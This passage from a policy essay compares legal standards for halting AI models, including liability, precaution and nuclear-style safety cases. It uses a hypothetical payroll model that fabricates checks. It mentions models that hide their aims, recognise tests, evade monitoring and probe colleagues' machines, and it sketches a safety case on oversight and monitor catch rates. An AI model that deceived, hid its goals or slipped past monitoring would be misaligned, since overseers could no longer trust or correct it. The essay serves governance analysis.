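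The complaint relies heavily on the companies' own words. It cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". This is useful evidence that a risk exists, and Anthropic can't easily dismiss it. But the estimate concerns the future of AI in general, so it does not show that any particular model is dangerous or how much an order against five American companies would reduce the risk. The complaint also lists recent incidents, which are closer to the kind of evidence courts are used to. In one, an AI agent submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police.

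The *Winter* test does not bind California's courts, which use their own sliding scale to decide on temporary orders. The plaintiffs face another obstacle, because private parties can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. Before the suit, lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were already cautious about whether anyone could sue to prevent an AI catastrophe.

### Damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

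The threat of damages could make developers more careful without any court order, but it stops working when the damages are more than a developer can pay. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $13 million per life, roughly the value that US regulators use in cost-benefit analysis, the damages would be $13 trillion. That would bankrupt any developer, so it would have no financial reason to prevent the harm from being ten times worse. According to the November complaint, Anthropic has told investors that even the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

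In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of catastrophe before one happens, through punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where a model does harm that the developer can pay for but that could have been catastrophic. Suppose an escaped agent does $20 million of damage, and the court finds that running it carried a one in ten chance of a near miss and a one in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from catastrophe is $1 billion. Since the developer pays only when a near miss occurs, the punitive award has to be $10 billion for its expected cost to equal that loss.

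Current law would not allow this. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary for a general audience, identifies two gaps: the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages. A $10 billion punitive award would be 500 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution rarely permits a ratio of ten or more. Legislators could adopt strict liability and lower the standard of proof, but they could not remove a constitutional limit. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators of both parties want to make AI companies liable for attacks by rogue agents, which is a simpler idea than Weil's.

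The proposal also requires a court to estimate the probability of catastrophe. If the chance in the example were one in a million, the right award would be $100 million instead of $10 billion, and no expert could reliably tell a jury which figure was correct. Regulators who use the cost formula have the same problem. But a damages award still lets the developer continue if it thinks the model is worth the expected cost, so an error in the estimate may do less harm than a mistaken halt.

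Another objection is that developers might eliminate the near misses without reducing the danger behind them. Weil accepted this point in the discussion of his summary. He answers that the award should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A developer that fixed the underlying problem would then save much more than one that only suppressed its symptoms. But a court would need to know how the smaller harm and the larger risk are connected, which is much of what researchers are still trying to find out.

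Weil disagrees with other supporters of AI regulation about how much to rely on the courts. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulators take over. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. By February 2026, he had added a liability insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026).

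In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Misalignment may be such a risk. A model that hides its aims until it can act on them might cause no near misses, so no plaintiff would have a case to bring before the catastrophe.

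## Environmental and chemical law: acting before harm is proved

Many environmental statutes let regulators restrict a substance without waiting for a victim to sue, even while scientists still disagree about whether it harms anyone. Supporters usually justify this with the precautionary principle. The term covers at least three different rules, which would not all lead to the same decision in the Friday case.

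### Three versions of precaution

The mildest version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under it, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A regulator following this principle could still leave the payroll model on sale because a halt would cost too much, but not merely because the 14 false reports fall short of proof.

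A second version permits regulators to act. In 1998, the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on exporting British beef, which the EU had imposed to stop the spread of mad cow disease. The court held that the EU may protect people from risks without waiting for "the reality and seriousness of those risks" to become fully apparent. Under this version, the regulator may halt the payroll model but does not have to.

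The strongest version makes the producer prove safety. Drug approval works this way, as do the EU's rules on pesticides and food additives. Under such a rule, the payroll model could not go on sale yet.

International declarations do not always distinguish these versions. In 1987, the North Sea countries agreed that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. By 1990, they had promised to act even with "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". The later promise would have justified banning almost anything if it had not been limited to substances that are toxic, persistent and liable to build up in living things. Because of that limit, it still required some evidence about the substance itself.

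### Europe: less than proof, more than conjecture

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set out how the Commission meant to use the principle. One aim was to stop governments from using precaution as a cover for protectionism. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, regulators may use the principle to stop the distribution of a product or order its withdrawal.

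Regulators first have to identify a possible harmful effect and get a scientific evaluation that is as complete as possible and identifies the uncertainties. How much risk to accept is then a political decision. Any measure should be proportionate, consistent with measures in similar cases and open to review, and regulators should compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of doing nothing.

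A prior approval requirement reverses the burden of proof, because the law treats the product as dangerous until the company shows otherwise. Where the law does not require approval, the authorities or the public may have to demonstrate the danger. A particular measure can shift the burden to the producer, but the European Commission rejected this as a general rule.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002). In December 1998, the EU withdrew its authorization for several antibiotics used in feed to make animals grow faster. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, so that related medicines would stop working. Pfizer, which made one of the antibiotics, virginiamycin, argued that the EU had assessed the risk wrongly. The Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that a risk assessment does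 not have to provide "conclusive scientific evidence", but that a ban cannot rest on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a note in the *German Law Journal*).

In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day, the Court of First Instance applied the same test to another of the antibiotics, requiring that the risk appear to be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time". The court explained that a purely hypothetical risk is not enough because nobody can prove that an antibiotic in animal feed poses no risk now or in the future. Regulators could therefore ban every additive if hypothetical risks were enough.

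Because the EU could act on weak evidence, the court insisted on a careful process. Scientific advice has to be independent, transparent and of high quality. The court allowed the ban on virginiamycin even though the EU's expert committee had concluded that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk. But a regulator that rejects its experts' advice must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. In *Alpharma*, the EU had not obtained the committee's opinion on the antibiotic in question. The court said this is acceptable only in exceptional circumstances.

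The court also gave the EU wide discretion, since it checked only for manifest errors and abuses of power. Its judgments therefore show how little evidence a ban can legally rest on, but they don't establish that these bans were wise given the evidence.

### No data, no market

The EU appears to have chosen the strongest version of precaution for industrial chemicals. Its 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, has an article headed "No data, no market". A company may not make or import a tonne or more of a substance per year until it has registered the substance with the European Chemicals Agency, and larger quantities require more data.

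In practice, REACH is less strict than its slogan suggests. The agency checks that a substance's file is complete before registering it, but does not have to find that the substance is safe. Companies have to justify continued use only for listed substances of particular concern, including some carcinogens. They must show either that they adequately control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists. To restrict other substances, the authorities must show an unacceptable risk.

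REACH therefore requires every company to produce evidence but only some to prove safety. An AI law could do the same by requiring developers to submit test results before release, while leaving the regulator with the burden of persuasion for a halt. This would help because developers hold most of the evidence. But a file can be complete and still uninformative. The payroll developer, for example, would have tested the model with a broken tool only if the regulator had thought to require that test.

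### Leaded gasoline and benzene

American courts have disagreed about how much an agency must show. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), manufacturers challenged limits on lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health. Lead was known to be poisonous, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also swallowed lead in food, and some children ate lead paint, so researchers could not isolate the effect of car exhaust. They also had no unexposed control group, because everyone breathed in some lead.

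The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove actual or at least probable harm. The court disagreed by five votes to four. It reasoned that danger depends on severity as well as probability, so a small risk of a great harm can count. EPA could rely on suspected relationships, trends and "theoretical projections from imperfect data", though not on "hunches or wild guesses". It could also consider lead from all sources together, without isolating the effect of exhaust.

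EPA lowered the limit on lead in gasoline in steps over five years rather than banning it at once. The precaution turned out to be justified, as the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980 while leaded gasoline use declined.

Even the Clean Air Act was only partly precautionary. Before EPA could start setting national air quality standards for a pollutant, it had to find that the pollutant "has an adverse effect" on health or welfare, which the D.C. Circuit read as requiring actual harm. Congress had required more evidence for this finding because it led to lengthy and costly regulation in every state.

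In the *Benzene* case (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule limiting workers' exposure to benzene, which causes leukemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had no direct evidence that benzene caused leukemia at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless industry clearly proved otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit.

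Justice Stevens wrote that OSHA had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit "more likely than not" presented a significant risk. Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Justice Powell, who cast a fifth vote against the rule on other grounds, thought OSHA could rely on expert opinion if no known method produced a reasonable estimate. The four dissenters would have upheld the rule.

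The *Benzene* standard is less demanding than it sounds because "more likely than not" applies to the existence of a significant risk, and a significant risk can be small. Stevens suggested that a reasonable person might well consider a one in 1,000 chance of death significant. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year career, that is about one death per 2,000 workers, half the risk in Stevens's example. The low probability is part of the claim to be proved, as suggested earlier for thresholds as low as 2%.

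*Ethyl* and *Benzene* also differ less than they seem to. EPA had found a significant risk and explained why, while OSHA had not made such a finding. Stevens said that OSHA could use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and that deciding which risks are significant is largely a matter of policy. The greatest difference is that OSHA had tried to shift the burden of proof through its own policy. Stevens noted that Congress had shifted the burden for pesticides but not for workplaces.

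Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) argues that *Benzene*'s demand for numbers forces agencies to choose between doing nothing and pretending to be more certain than they are. That demand would be especially harmful for AI because nobody knows the base rate of dangerous models. The decision also caused a long delay. OSHA did not reissue the same limit until 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk.

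### Toxic substances: from asbestos to the 2016 amendments

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 covers most industrial chemicals in the United States. It originally let EPA restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" rule that gave adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA used this power to ban almost all products containing asbestos, by then a well-established cause of cancer.

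In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, overturned most of the ban. The court found that EPA had mainly compared a complete ban with doing nothing, and should have estimated the costs and benefits of milder options too. EPA had also not properly examined whether substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes, might be dangerous. The judges considered some of the bans absurdly expensive because they would have cost $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years. EPA completed no other ban on an existing chemical under this power before Congress amended the law in 2016.

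The EU's principle of proportionality also calls for the least onerous suitable measure, yet the ban on feed antibiotics survived. The Court of First Instance would have struck it down only if it was "manifestly inappropriate", whereas the Fifth Circuit went through EPA's analysis product by product. A "least burdensome" clause in an AI statute might therefore be harmless or might block nearly every halt, depending on how closely courts review the regulator's decision. A regulator with three days to decide could not estimate the costs and benefits of every intermediate option.

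The 2016 amendments removed the "least burdensome" requirement. EPA now ignores costs when deciding whether an existing chemical poses an unreasonable risk and considers them only when choosing restrictions. In 2024, it banned chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported into the United States.

Congress also changed the rule for new chemicals. A company used to notify EPA and could start production after 90 days if the agency did nothing, much as new drugs won automatic approval before 1962. Now production can begin only after EPA makes a finding, such as that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk. If EPA has too little information, it must restrict or prohibit the chemical until it knows more. If it misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait. However, the law does not require companies to submit a standard set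 of safety tests with every notice.

The table shows roughly how the payroll model would fare if these laws covered software.

| Law | What someone must show | Payroll model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, national standards (1970) | EPA: an actual adverse effect | No action, since nobody has reported harm |
| Clean Air Act, fuel additives, after *Ethyl* | EPA: a significant risk | Probably restrictions, introduced in steps |
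| Workplace safety law, after *Benzene* | OSHA: more likely than not, a significant risk | Restrictions, if the regulator makes and supports that finding |
| TSCA before 2016, existing chemical | EPA: an unreasonable risk that no milder rule would adequately reduce | Stays on sale while the regulator studies milder rules |
| TSCA since 2016, new chemical | EPA: an unreasonable risk is not likely | No unrestricted sale until better tests exist |
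| REACH, registration | Company: the required data | On sale, if the file is complete |

### How often precaution is mistaken

Critics of precaution say it leads governments to regulate harmless things. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner tested this claim for the European Environment Agency. They collected 88 alleged false alarms by searching the literature and interviewing experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks. They then compared each case with the best scientific reviews available.

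"The precautionary principle and false alarms" reviewed 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. It counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. In about a third of the cases the risk was real, and in another third the science was still unsettled. In most of the others, the government had never regulated, the critics had looked at only one of several risks, or reducing one risk would have increased another.

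The four genuine false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, US reluctance to allow food irradiation, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. The swine flu program began after 12 soldiers in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. The government set aside $135 million for vaccines and vaccinated 40 million people, but the epidemic never came, and the program led to some deaths. One adviser had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. This would have kept most of the protection at much less risk, but the committee's minutes record no real discussion of it.

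Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced", but their numbers can't support that. They counted four false alarms among 88 cases, but they started from cases that critics had complained about rather than a sample of precautionary decisions, so the figure doesn't measure how often precautionary regulation is mistaken. Their definition also treats unsettled cases as if they were not mistakes. If half of those cases involved regulation and turned out to be harmless, the total would rise from four to about 19. They also left out rules that were far too strict for a small but real risk. The review does show that many famous examples of overreaction are poor examples.

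False halts of AI models would be even harder to count. Once a model is off the market, there is no new evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and few people will pay to prove that a withdrawn product was harmless. To learn from its mistakes, a regulator would have to keep testing some of the models it had halted.

### Risks on every side

In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Cass Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle gives no guidance because every option carries risks. If uncertainty about harm is enough to forbid an action, it also forbids the alternatives, including doing nothing. Halting the payroll model, for example, might push its customers to a worse model or to tired clerks using spreadsheets, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both halting the model and leaving it running.

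This objection is strong against precaution as a slogan but weaker against the laws described here. The Clean Air Act let EPA control lead additives on a judgment of danger, but to ban an additive outright, EPA had to find that the likely replacement would not be as dangerous. The European Commission likewise requires regulators to compare acting with not acting, and accepts that doing nothing may be the right response.

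Regulators can sometimes avoid the choice by changing the product. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which protect cured meat from botulism, could also form carcinogens. A ban would have replaced the cancer risk with a risk of botulism. The US Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after monitoring began, nearly all bacon was free of confirmable levels of the carcinogens. For the payroll model, adding a "could not complete" box and an independent check of the logs might work similarly.

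Defenders of the principle also reply that it should apply only to catastrophic or irreversible harm, and Sunstein later accepted a version limited to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use it only when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the other options risk an unacceptable outcome, and people would lose little they care about by taking precautions. The payroll model does not qualify, because a company can correct a wrong salary. A model that breaks into other companies' systems comes closer, but it would often fail the last condition, since people care a lot about what powerful models can do for them. The narrower principle therefore answers Sunstein's objection but gives little guidance on most halts.

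A more technical objection, made by the philosopher Martin Peterson in 2006, is that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) disputes several of his premises, including the assumption that a catastrophe can always be traded off against lesser outcomes if its probability is low enough. Rejecting these premises may keep the principle logically consistent, but a regulator who refuses all such trade-offs still faces the problem of extreme stakes.

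### A Pfizer-style minimum for misalignment

*Pfizer* is useful for AI because it makes a minimum of evidence a legal requirement before costs are weighed. Under a similar rule, a misalignment finding would have to identify a particular harmful effect and support it with data that others can check, as the Friday file does.

The regulator would also need a risk assessment. In EU practice, officials identify the hazard, describe how serious it is, estimate how many people are exposed to it, and combine these into an estimate of the risk. The Friday file covers only the first step well. Suppose the tool was broken in all 200 test tasks and the model made up a check in 7% of them. If customers run 50,000 payroll tasks a month and their tools fail in 1% of them, the model would make up about 35 checks a month at the same rate. The regulator would then have to estimate how many of those would hide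 a real mistake in someone's pay. These figures could be badly wrong, but the developer can dispute each one, which it cannot do with a bare statement that the model seems deceptive.

Three days may be too short for a full assessment. The Court of First Instance said that authorities may act at very short notice when a full assessment is impossible and the risk is unacceptable. They still need the best evidence available at the time. For the payroll model, that would probably include an opinion from an independent expert, who could review the developer's explanation and write the opinion in a day.

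Evidence from other models is harder to use. Toxicologists routinely infer risks to people from experiments on animals, and regulators add a safety margin for the differences. An AI regulator might similarly rely on evidence of deception in an earlier model that the same developer trained in a similar way. The regulator would have to explain why the finding should apply to the newer model, and evidence from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive would be weaker. Disagreement among experts would not prevent a halt, because the European Commission tells regulators to consider minority views from credible scientists.

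A *Pfizer*-style rule works least well when a model passes its tests but usually recognizes that it is being tested. Passing is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, but no data point to a harmful effect, so the danger is still hypothetical in the court's sense. A regulator could refuse to approve such a model under a system of prior approval, or demand better tests under a rule like "no data, no market", but it would have trouble withdrawing the model once it was on sale.

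Unlike *Pfizer*, World Trade Organization rules on food safety require a country that restricts a product on insufficient evidence to look for better evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The European Commission ties the length of such measures to scientific progress rather than a fixed date. That makes sense for antibiotic resistance, which takes years to study, but AI models go out of date so quickly that an open-ended halt would often be permanent in practice. An order halting the payroll model should therefore specify which tests could lift it, who will run them, and when the results are due.

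## Reasonable assurance: nuclear licensing and safety cases

A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor in the United States must provide "reasonable assurance" that the reactor will not endanger the public. Nuclear regulators have used the phrase since the 1950s, and it has also appeared in AI bills. An accident involving either a reactor or an advanced AI model could be catastrophic, and nobody can prove that one will never happen. But the phrase has other meanings in medical device law and auditing, so legislators who borrow it should specify which meaning they intend.

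### Licensing a reactor

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may license a reactor to operate only if it finds that the reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety. The eCFR's *Issuance of operating license* requires reasonable assurance that the applicant can run the reactor without endangering the public and will follow the regulations. Under the NRC rule mentioned earlier, the applicant bears the burden of proof, so it does not get a license if the evidence is evenly balanced. *10 C.F.R. § 53.1387*, part of a newer set of licensing rules, keeps the phrase "reasonable assurance".

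No statute defines how much protection is adequate. In 1986, the NRC adopted a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living nearby, but it does not treat this goal as the legal definition of adequate protection. The D.C. Circuit has let the NRC decide case by case, though in 1987 it ruled that the NRC may not consider costs when deciding what adequate protection requires.

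The NRC's predecessor also applied the reasonable assurance standard when it issued construction permits. In the 1950s, it gave a company a permit to build an experimental reactor between Detroit and Toledo, after finding reasonable assurance that a reactor of that general type could run there without undue risk. Three labor unions objected that nobody had shown this particular reactor to be safe. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electrical Workers* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the permit because the definitive safety finding could wait until the company applied to operate the reactor.

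Justice Douglas predicted in dissent that once the company had spent millions, the pressure to grant the license would be hard to resist. The reactor got its license, and part of its fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt. An AI developer that has spent billions on training creates similar pressure when it asks to release the model, which is a reason to require some evidence of safety before training starts.

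### Oyster Creek

In a dispute over Oyster Creek, a reactor in New Jersey, the NRC explained how sure it has to be before it renews a license. The reactor's license was due to expire in April 2009, and its owner, AmerGen, wanted to run it for another 20 years. In the 1980s, water had leaked into sand around the drywell, the steel shell that encloses the reactor, and the wet sand had corroded the steel. Workers later removed the sand and coated the steel with epoxy. AmerGen planned to measure the shell's thickness with ultrasound every four years, but six citizens' groups argued that this was not often enough.

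The groups said reasonable assurance meant 95% confidence that the steel was thick enough. In the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2009), the commissioners rejected this figure and defining it by any percentage. They said reasonable assurance depends on "sound technical judgment of the particulars of a case" and on compliance with the regulations. AmerGen had to prove that compliance by a preponderance of the evidence.

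As in the *Benzene* case, the caution comes from what must be proved. Oyster Creek's existing license required the shell to withstand twice the stress it would experience in a particular accident scenario, which included an earthquake. AmerGen therefore had to show that the shell more likely than not had this margin, which is more demanding than showing a 51% chance that the reactor was safe.

The evidence was mostly measurements and calculations. Engineers at General Electric had calculated that the shell would meet the requirement if it was 0.736 inches thick throughout the corroded region. The thinnest area that the licensing board relied on averaged 0.800 inches, which left 0.064 inches to spare. The board thought further corrosion unlikely, but calculated that even at the highest plausible rate the shell would lose only 0.014 inches between measurements. At that rate, the spare steel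 would last about 18 years, slightly less than the term of the new license, so the case for safety depended on AmerGen continuing to measure the shell. In NRC (2007), the board found that the measurement schedule and the rest of AmerGen's maintenance program, such as inspecting the epoxy and checking the drains for leaks, together provided reasonable assurance.

Although AmerGen bore the burden of persuasion, the groups opposing it had to produce evidence for each specific objection before AmerGen had to respond. For example, the groups showed that a trough for collecting leaked water had deteriorated in the past, but the NRC held that this was not enough evidence that it would deteriorate again. The groups had one expert witness, while AmerGen had 15 and the agency's staff had five. Critics of an AI model would be even worse off under this rule if they could not test the model themselves.

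The groups also argued that General Electric had used an overly favorable assumption, and that the shell needed to be about 0.844 inches thick. If so, the thinnest area would have failed. The board refused to hear this argument because the calculation dated from 1991 and the groups should have challenged it at the start. The board therefore based its finding on a number that nobody had been able to contest at the hearing. According to the NRC, a separate study by Sandia National Laboratories that did not use the favorable assumption still supported the conclusion that the shell met the requirement.

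During maintenance in late 2008, after the hearing, a coating meant to keep water out peeled away, and workers found puddles in four of the ten sections around the shell. The workers were there only because they were behind schedule. In a partial dissent, Commissioner Gregory Jaczko pointed out that AmerGen's witnesses had described the epoxy as "pristine", but inspectors had now found blisters in it. He wanted another full inspection in 2010 instead of 2012. The majority kept the original schedule because one blister had broken and the steel under it had lost only about 0.003 inches. A letter from NRC (2009) reported in October that the shell still met the engineering code. Oyster Creek closed in 2018 without having had an accident that would have tested the shell.

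The conditions on the Oyster Creek license may be its most useful part for AI. They required AmerGen to keep inspecting the shell and to commission a better computer analysis. An AI regulator could likewise accept a safety argument only while the developer keeps testing the model, but it would have to check that the tests happen and reconsider the argument if they reveal problems. The time allowed for objections also matters. In March, NRC (2026) proposed a faster timetable for hearings on most license applications, which could make it harder for opponents to prepare even if the standard of proof stays the same.

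### Devices and auditors

Makers of the riskiest medical devices, such as implanted defibrillators, must show the FDA "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". As with drugs, a device counts as safe if its probable benefits outweigh its probable risks. The maker must show this with valid scientific evidence, which can include well-documented case histories as well as controlled trials, but not isolated reports or unsupported opinions.

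Device law therefore counts a product's benefits in its favor, while a reactor has to provide adequate protection however useful its electricity is. An AI model that finds cancers doctors miss but sometimes makes up a test result might pass the device version of the standard and fail the nuclear one.

Auditors use "reasonable assurance" to mean high but not absolute confidence. After an audit that provides it, they state that in their opinion a company's accounts are fair. They can also do less work and provide only limited assurance, stating that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong.

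Most tests for misalignment would support at best a statement of the second kind, since the testers looked for misconduct for a limited time and found none. Auditors can give a firmer opinion on accounts partly because accounting standards define what correct accounts look like. AI evaluators have no comparable standards yet. OpenAI has announced support for AB 1405, a California bill on standards for AI auditors.

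### How a safety case carries the burden

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as energy and transportation adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Critics of the older approach, which relied on detailed design rules, thought companies could follow the rules without ever examining whether the whole system was safe.

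The developer states a top claim, for example that the risk is below a given level, and the conditions under which the claim holds. It divides the top claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It should also record and answer the doubts about each claim, which some engineers call "defeaters". Someone else then reviews the case before an official or executive decides. The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing, so the developer bears the burden of persuasion.

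A safety case must explain why good test results mean that the risk is acceptable, not just present the results. This explanation matters most for rare disasters. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a limit of one chance in ten million per year that a model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. To show with 95% confidence, from operating experience alone, that a model meets this limit, a developer would need about 30 million years without such an event.

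In their sketch, the developer argues instead that the model is not capable enough to cause a disaster, even if someone wanted it to. This inability argument was reasonable for many models in 2024, but it is much harder to make now that AI agents have broken into real companies' systems. A developer therefore has to argue that its safeguards would stop a misaligned model, or that the model is not misaligned.

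### A small safety case

Suppose the payroll model's developer also wants to use it to fix bugs in the company's own code, including the code that monitors AI models. The top claim is that the model will not seriously undermine its developer's oversight in this use. The claim covers one version of the model, working on bugs for three months without internet access. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already extends in some cases to internal use where a model might circumvent oversight.

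| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt | Support today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model is unlikely to try to undermine oversight | Behavior in tests, written reasoning, probes | It may recognize the tests, and it has filed false reports | **Weakest** |
| 2. It cannot switch off or change the live monitoring | Limits on its access, and attempts by security staff to get around them | Undiscovered flaws in the software | Moderate |
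| 3. The monitoring will catch any serious attempt | Replays of past incidents and planted attempts | A new kind of attempt may look different | Moderate |
| 4. Staff will stop the model in time | Drills and records of past alerts | Staff may misjudge an alert | Moderate |

The first claim has the weakest support because it is about what the model tends to do, including in situations that nobody has tested. The other three are mainly about software and people, which the developer can examine more directly. The developer should therefore try to build a case that would still hold if the first claim were false.

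Suppose there is a 40% chance that the model makes a serious attempt during the three months. Assume that the second claim holds, that the monitoring catches 90% of such attempts, and that staff respond properly to 95% of alerts. The chance that the model seriously undermines oversight is then 40% × (1 − 0.90 × 0.95), or about 6%. If the model can tell what the monitoring misses and the catch rate is really 50%, the figure rises to 21%. Even perfect monitoring would leave a 2% risk, because staff would still mishandle one alert in 20.

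OpenAI has published some evidence of the kind the third claim needs. It took a small set of situations from internal use in which a model had taken misaligned actions, and replayed them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. In one of those, the model explored other live machines and tried, without a good reason, to get into some that belonged to other employees. An outside reviewer might well consider that more serious. Replays also include only misconduct that somebody noticed the first time.

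On the fourth claim, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. That is fast enough for most purposes, but someone still has to give the order. OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the run after the June alert described earlier, so a reviewer should ask what has changed in how they decide whether to stop a run.

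### From "assurance" to "care" in California

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most expensive AI models, brought the phrase into AI politics. An earlier version required developers to write a safety protocol that would provide "reasonable assurance" that their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In August, after criticism from Anthropic and others, legislators changed the bill to require developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid such a risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, mainly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people use them.

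Reasonable assurance concerns the result, while reasonable care, a phrase from negligence law, concerns the developer's conduct. Suppose every careful developer runs the same tests, and everyone knows that the tests miss half of dangerous models. A developer that runs them may have taken reasonable care but could hardly claim to have provided reasonable assurance.

The change affected the burden of proof less than it appears to. SB 1047 never required a license, so under either version the state's attorney general would have had to sue and prove a violation. A bill that requires "reasonable assurance" but no license leaves most of the burden on the government.

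### From proposals to practice

Two papers from 2024 came closer to the nuclear approach. In *Affirmative safety*, Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep certain risks below thresholds set by a regulator. The evidence would cover the model's behavior, internal workings and training, as well as the developer's security and emergency plans. Having the regulator set the thresholds prevents developers from choosing ones they can easily meet. But showing that a risk is below a threshold requires measuring it, and nobody can yet do that reliably for misalignment.

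Buhl and colleagues recommended that companies start writing safety cases voluntarily and that governments consider requiring them later. They think a company's general safety framework is not enough, because the company must also explain why following it makes a particular model safe.

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Requiring documentation at that stage addresses Justice Douglas's worry better than a review just before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it had introduced safety cases, and it now requires one review before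 a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

OpenAI can change these rules because they are its own, and no outside official decides whether its safety case is good enough. But one of the leading developers now writes safety cases, which weakens the argument that they are impractical for AI.

### Is it a ban?

Opponents of this standard argue that it amounts to a ban, since nobody can yet prove that an advanced model is aligned. Supporters have to take this objection seriously because, as Buhl and colleagues accept, nobody knows how to reliably assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

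Reasonable assurance has never meant proof in nuclear law. The NRC noted in the Oyster Creek case that an applicant does not have to meet "an absolute standard". Requiring proof of alignment would amount to a ban on AI deployment. A developer can also make a narrower claim, such as that a possibly misaligned model could not do serious harm in a particular use. The payroll model's developer might succeed if the model only drafts payments and a separate program checks them, even if the developer could not justify letting the model pay people directly.

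This reply works less well for general-purpose models with millions of users. It also depends on engineering good enough for officials to exercise sound judgment. At Oyster Creek, officials could compare a measured thickness with a calculated minimum and require a margin of two. Testers have no such minimum for a model's honesty. Without one, officials could accept or reject almost any safety case according to their own sympathies.

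A safety standard can block approvals in practice even if it allows them in theory. The NRC approved no new reactors for construction between 1978 and 2012. Weak demand and high costs explain much of this gap, so it does not show that the standard prevented approvals. But slow and unpredictable licensing can add to those costs.

For the most dangerous uses, supporters can accept the objection. The rule exists to deny permission when a developer cannot make a reasonable case that a model will not, say, sabotage a power grid it controls. For ordinary uses, the regulator should ask for a much shorter case and, if the model is already on sale, allow time to write it. Demanding a full safety case for the payroll model within days would in effect halt its deployment.

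### Who argues the other side?

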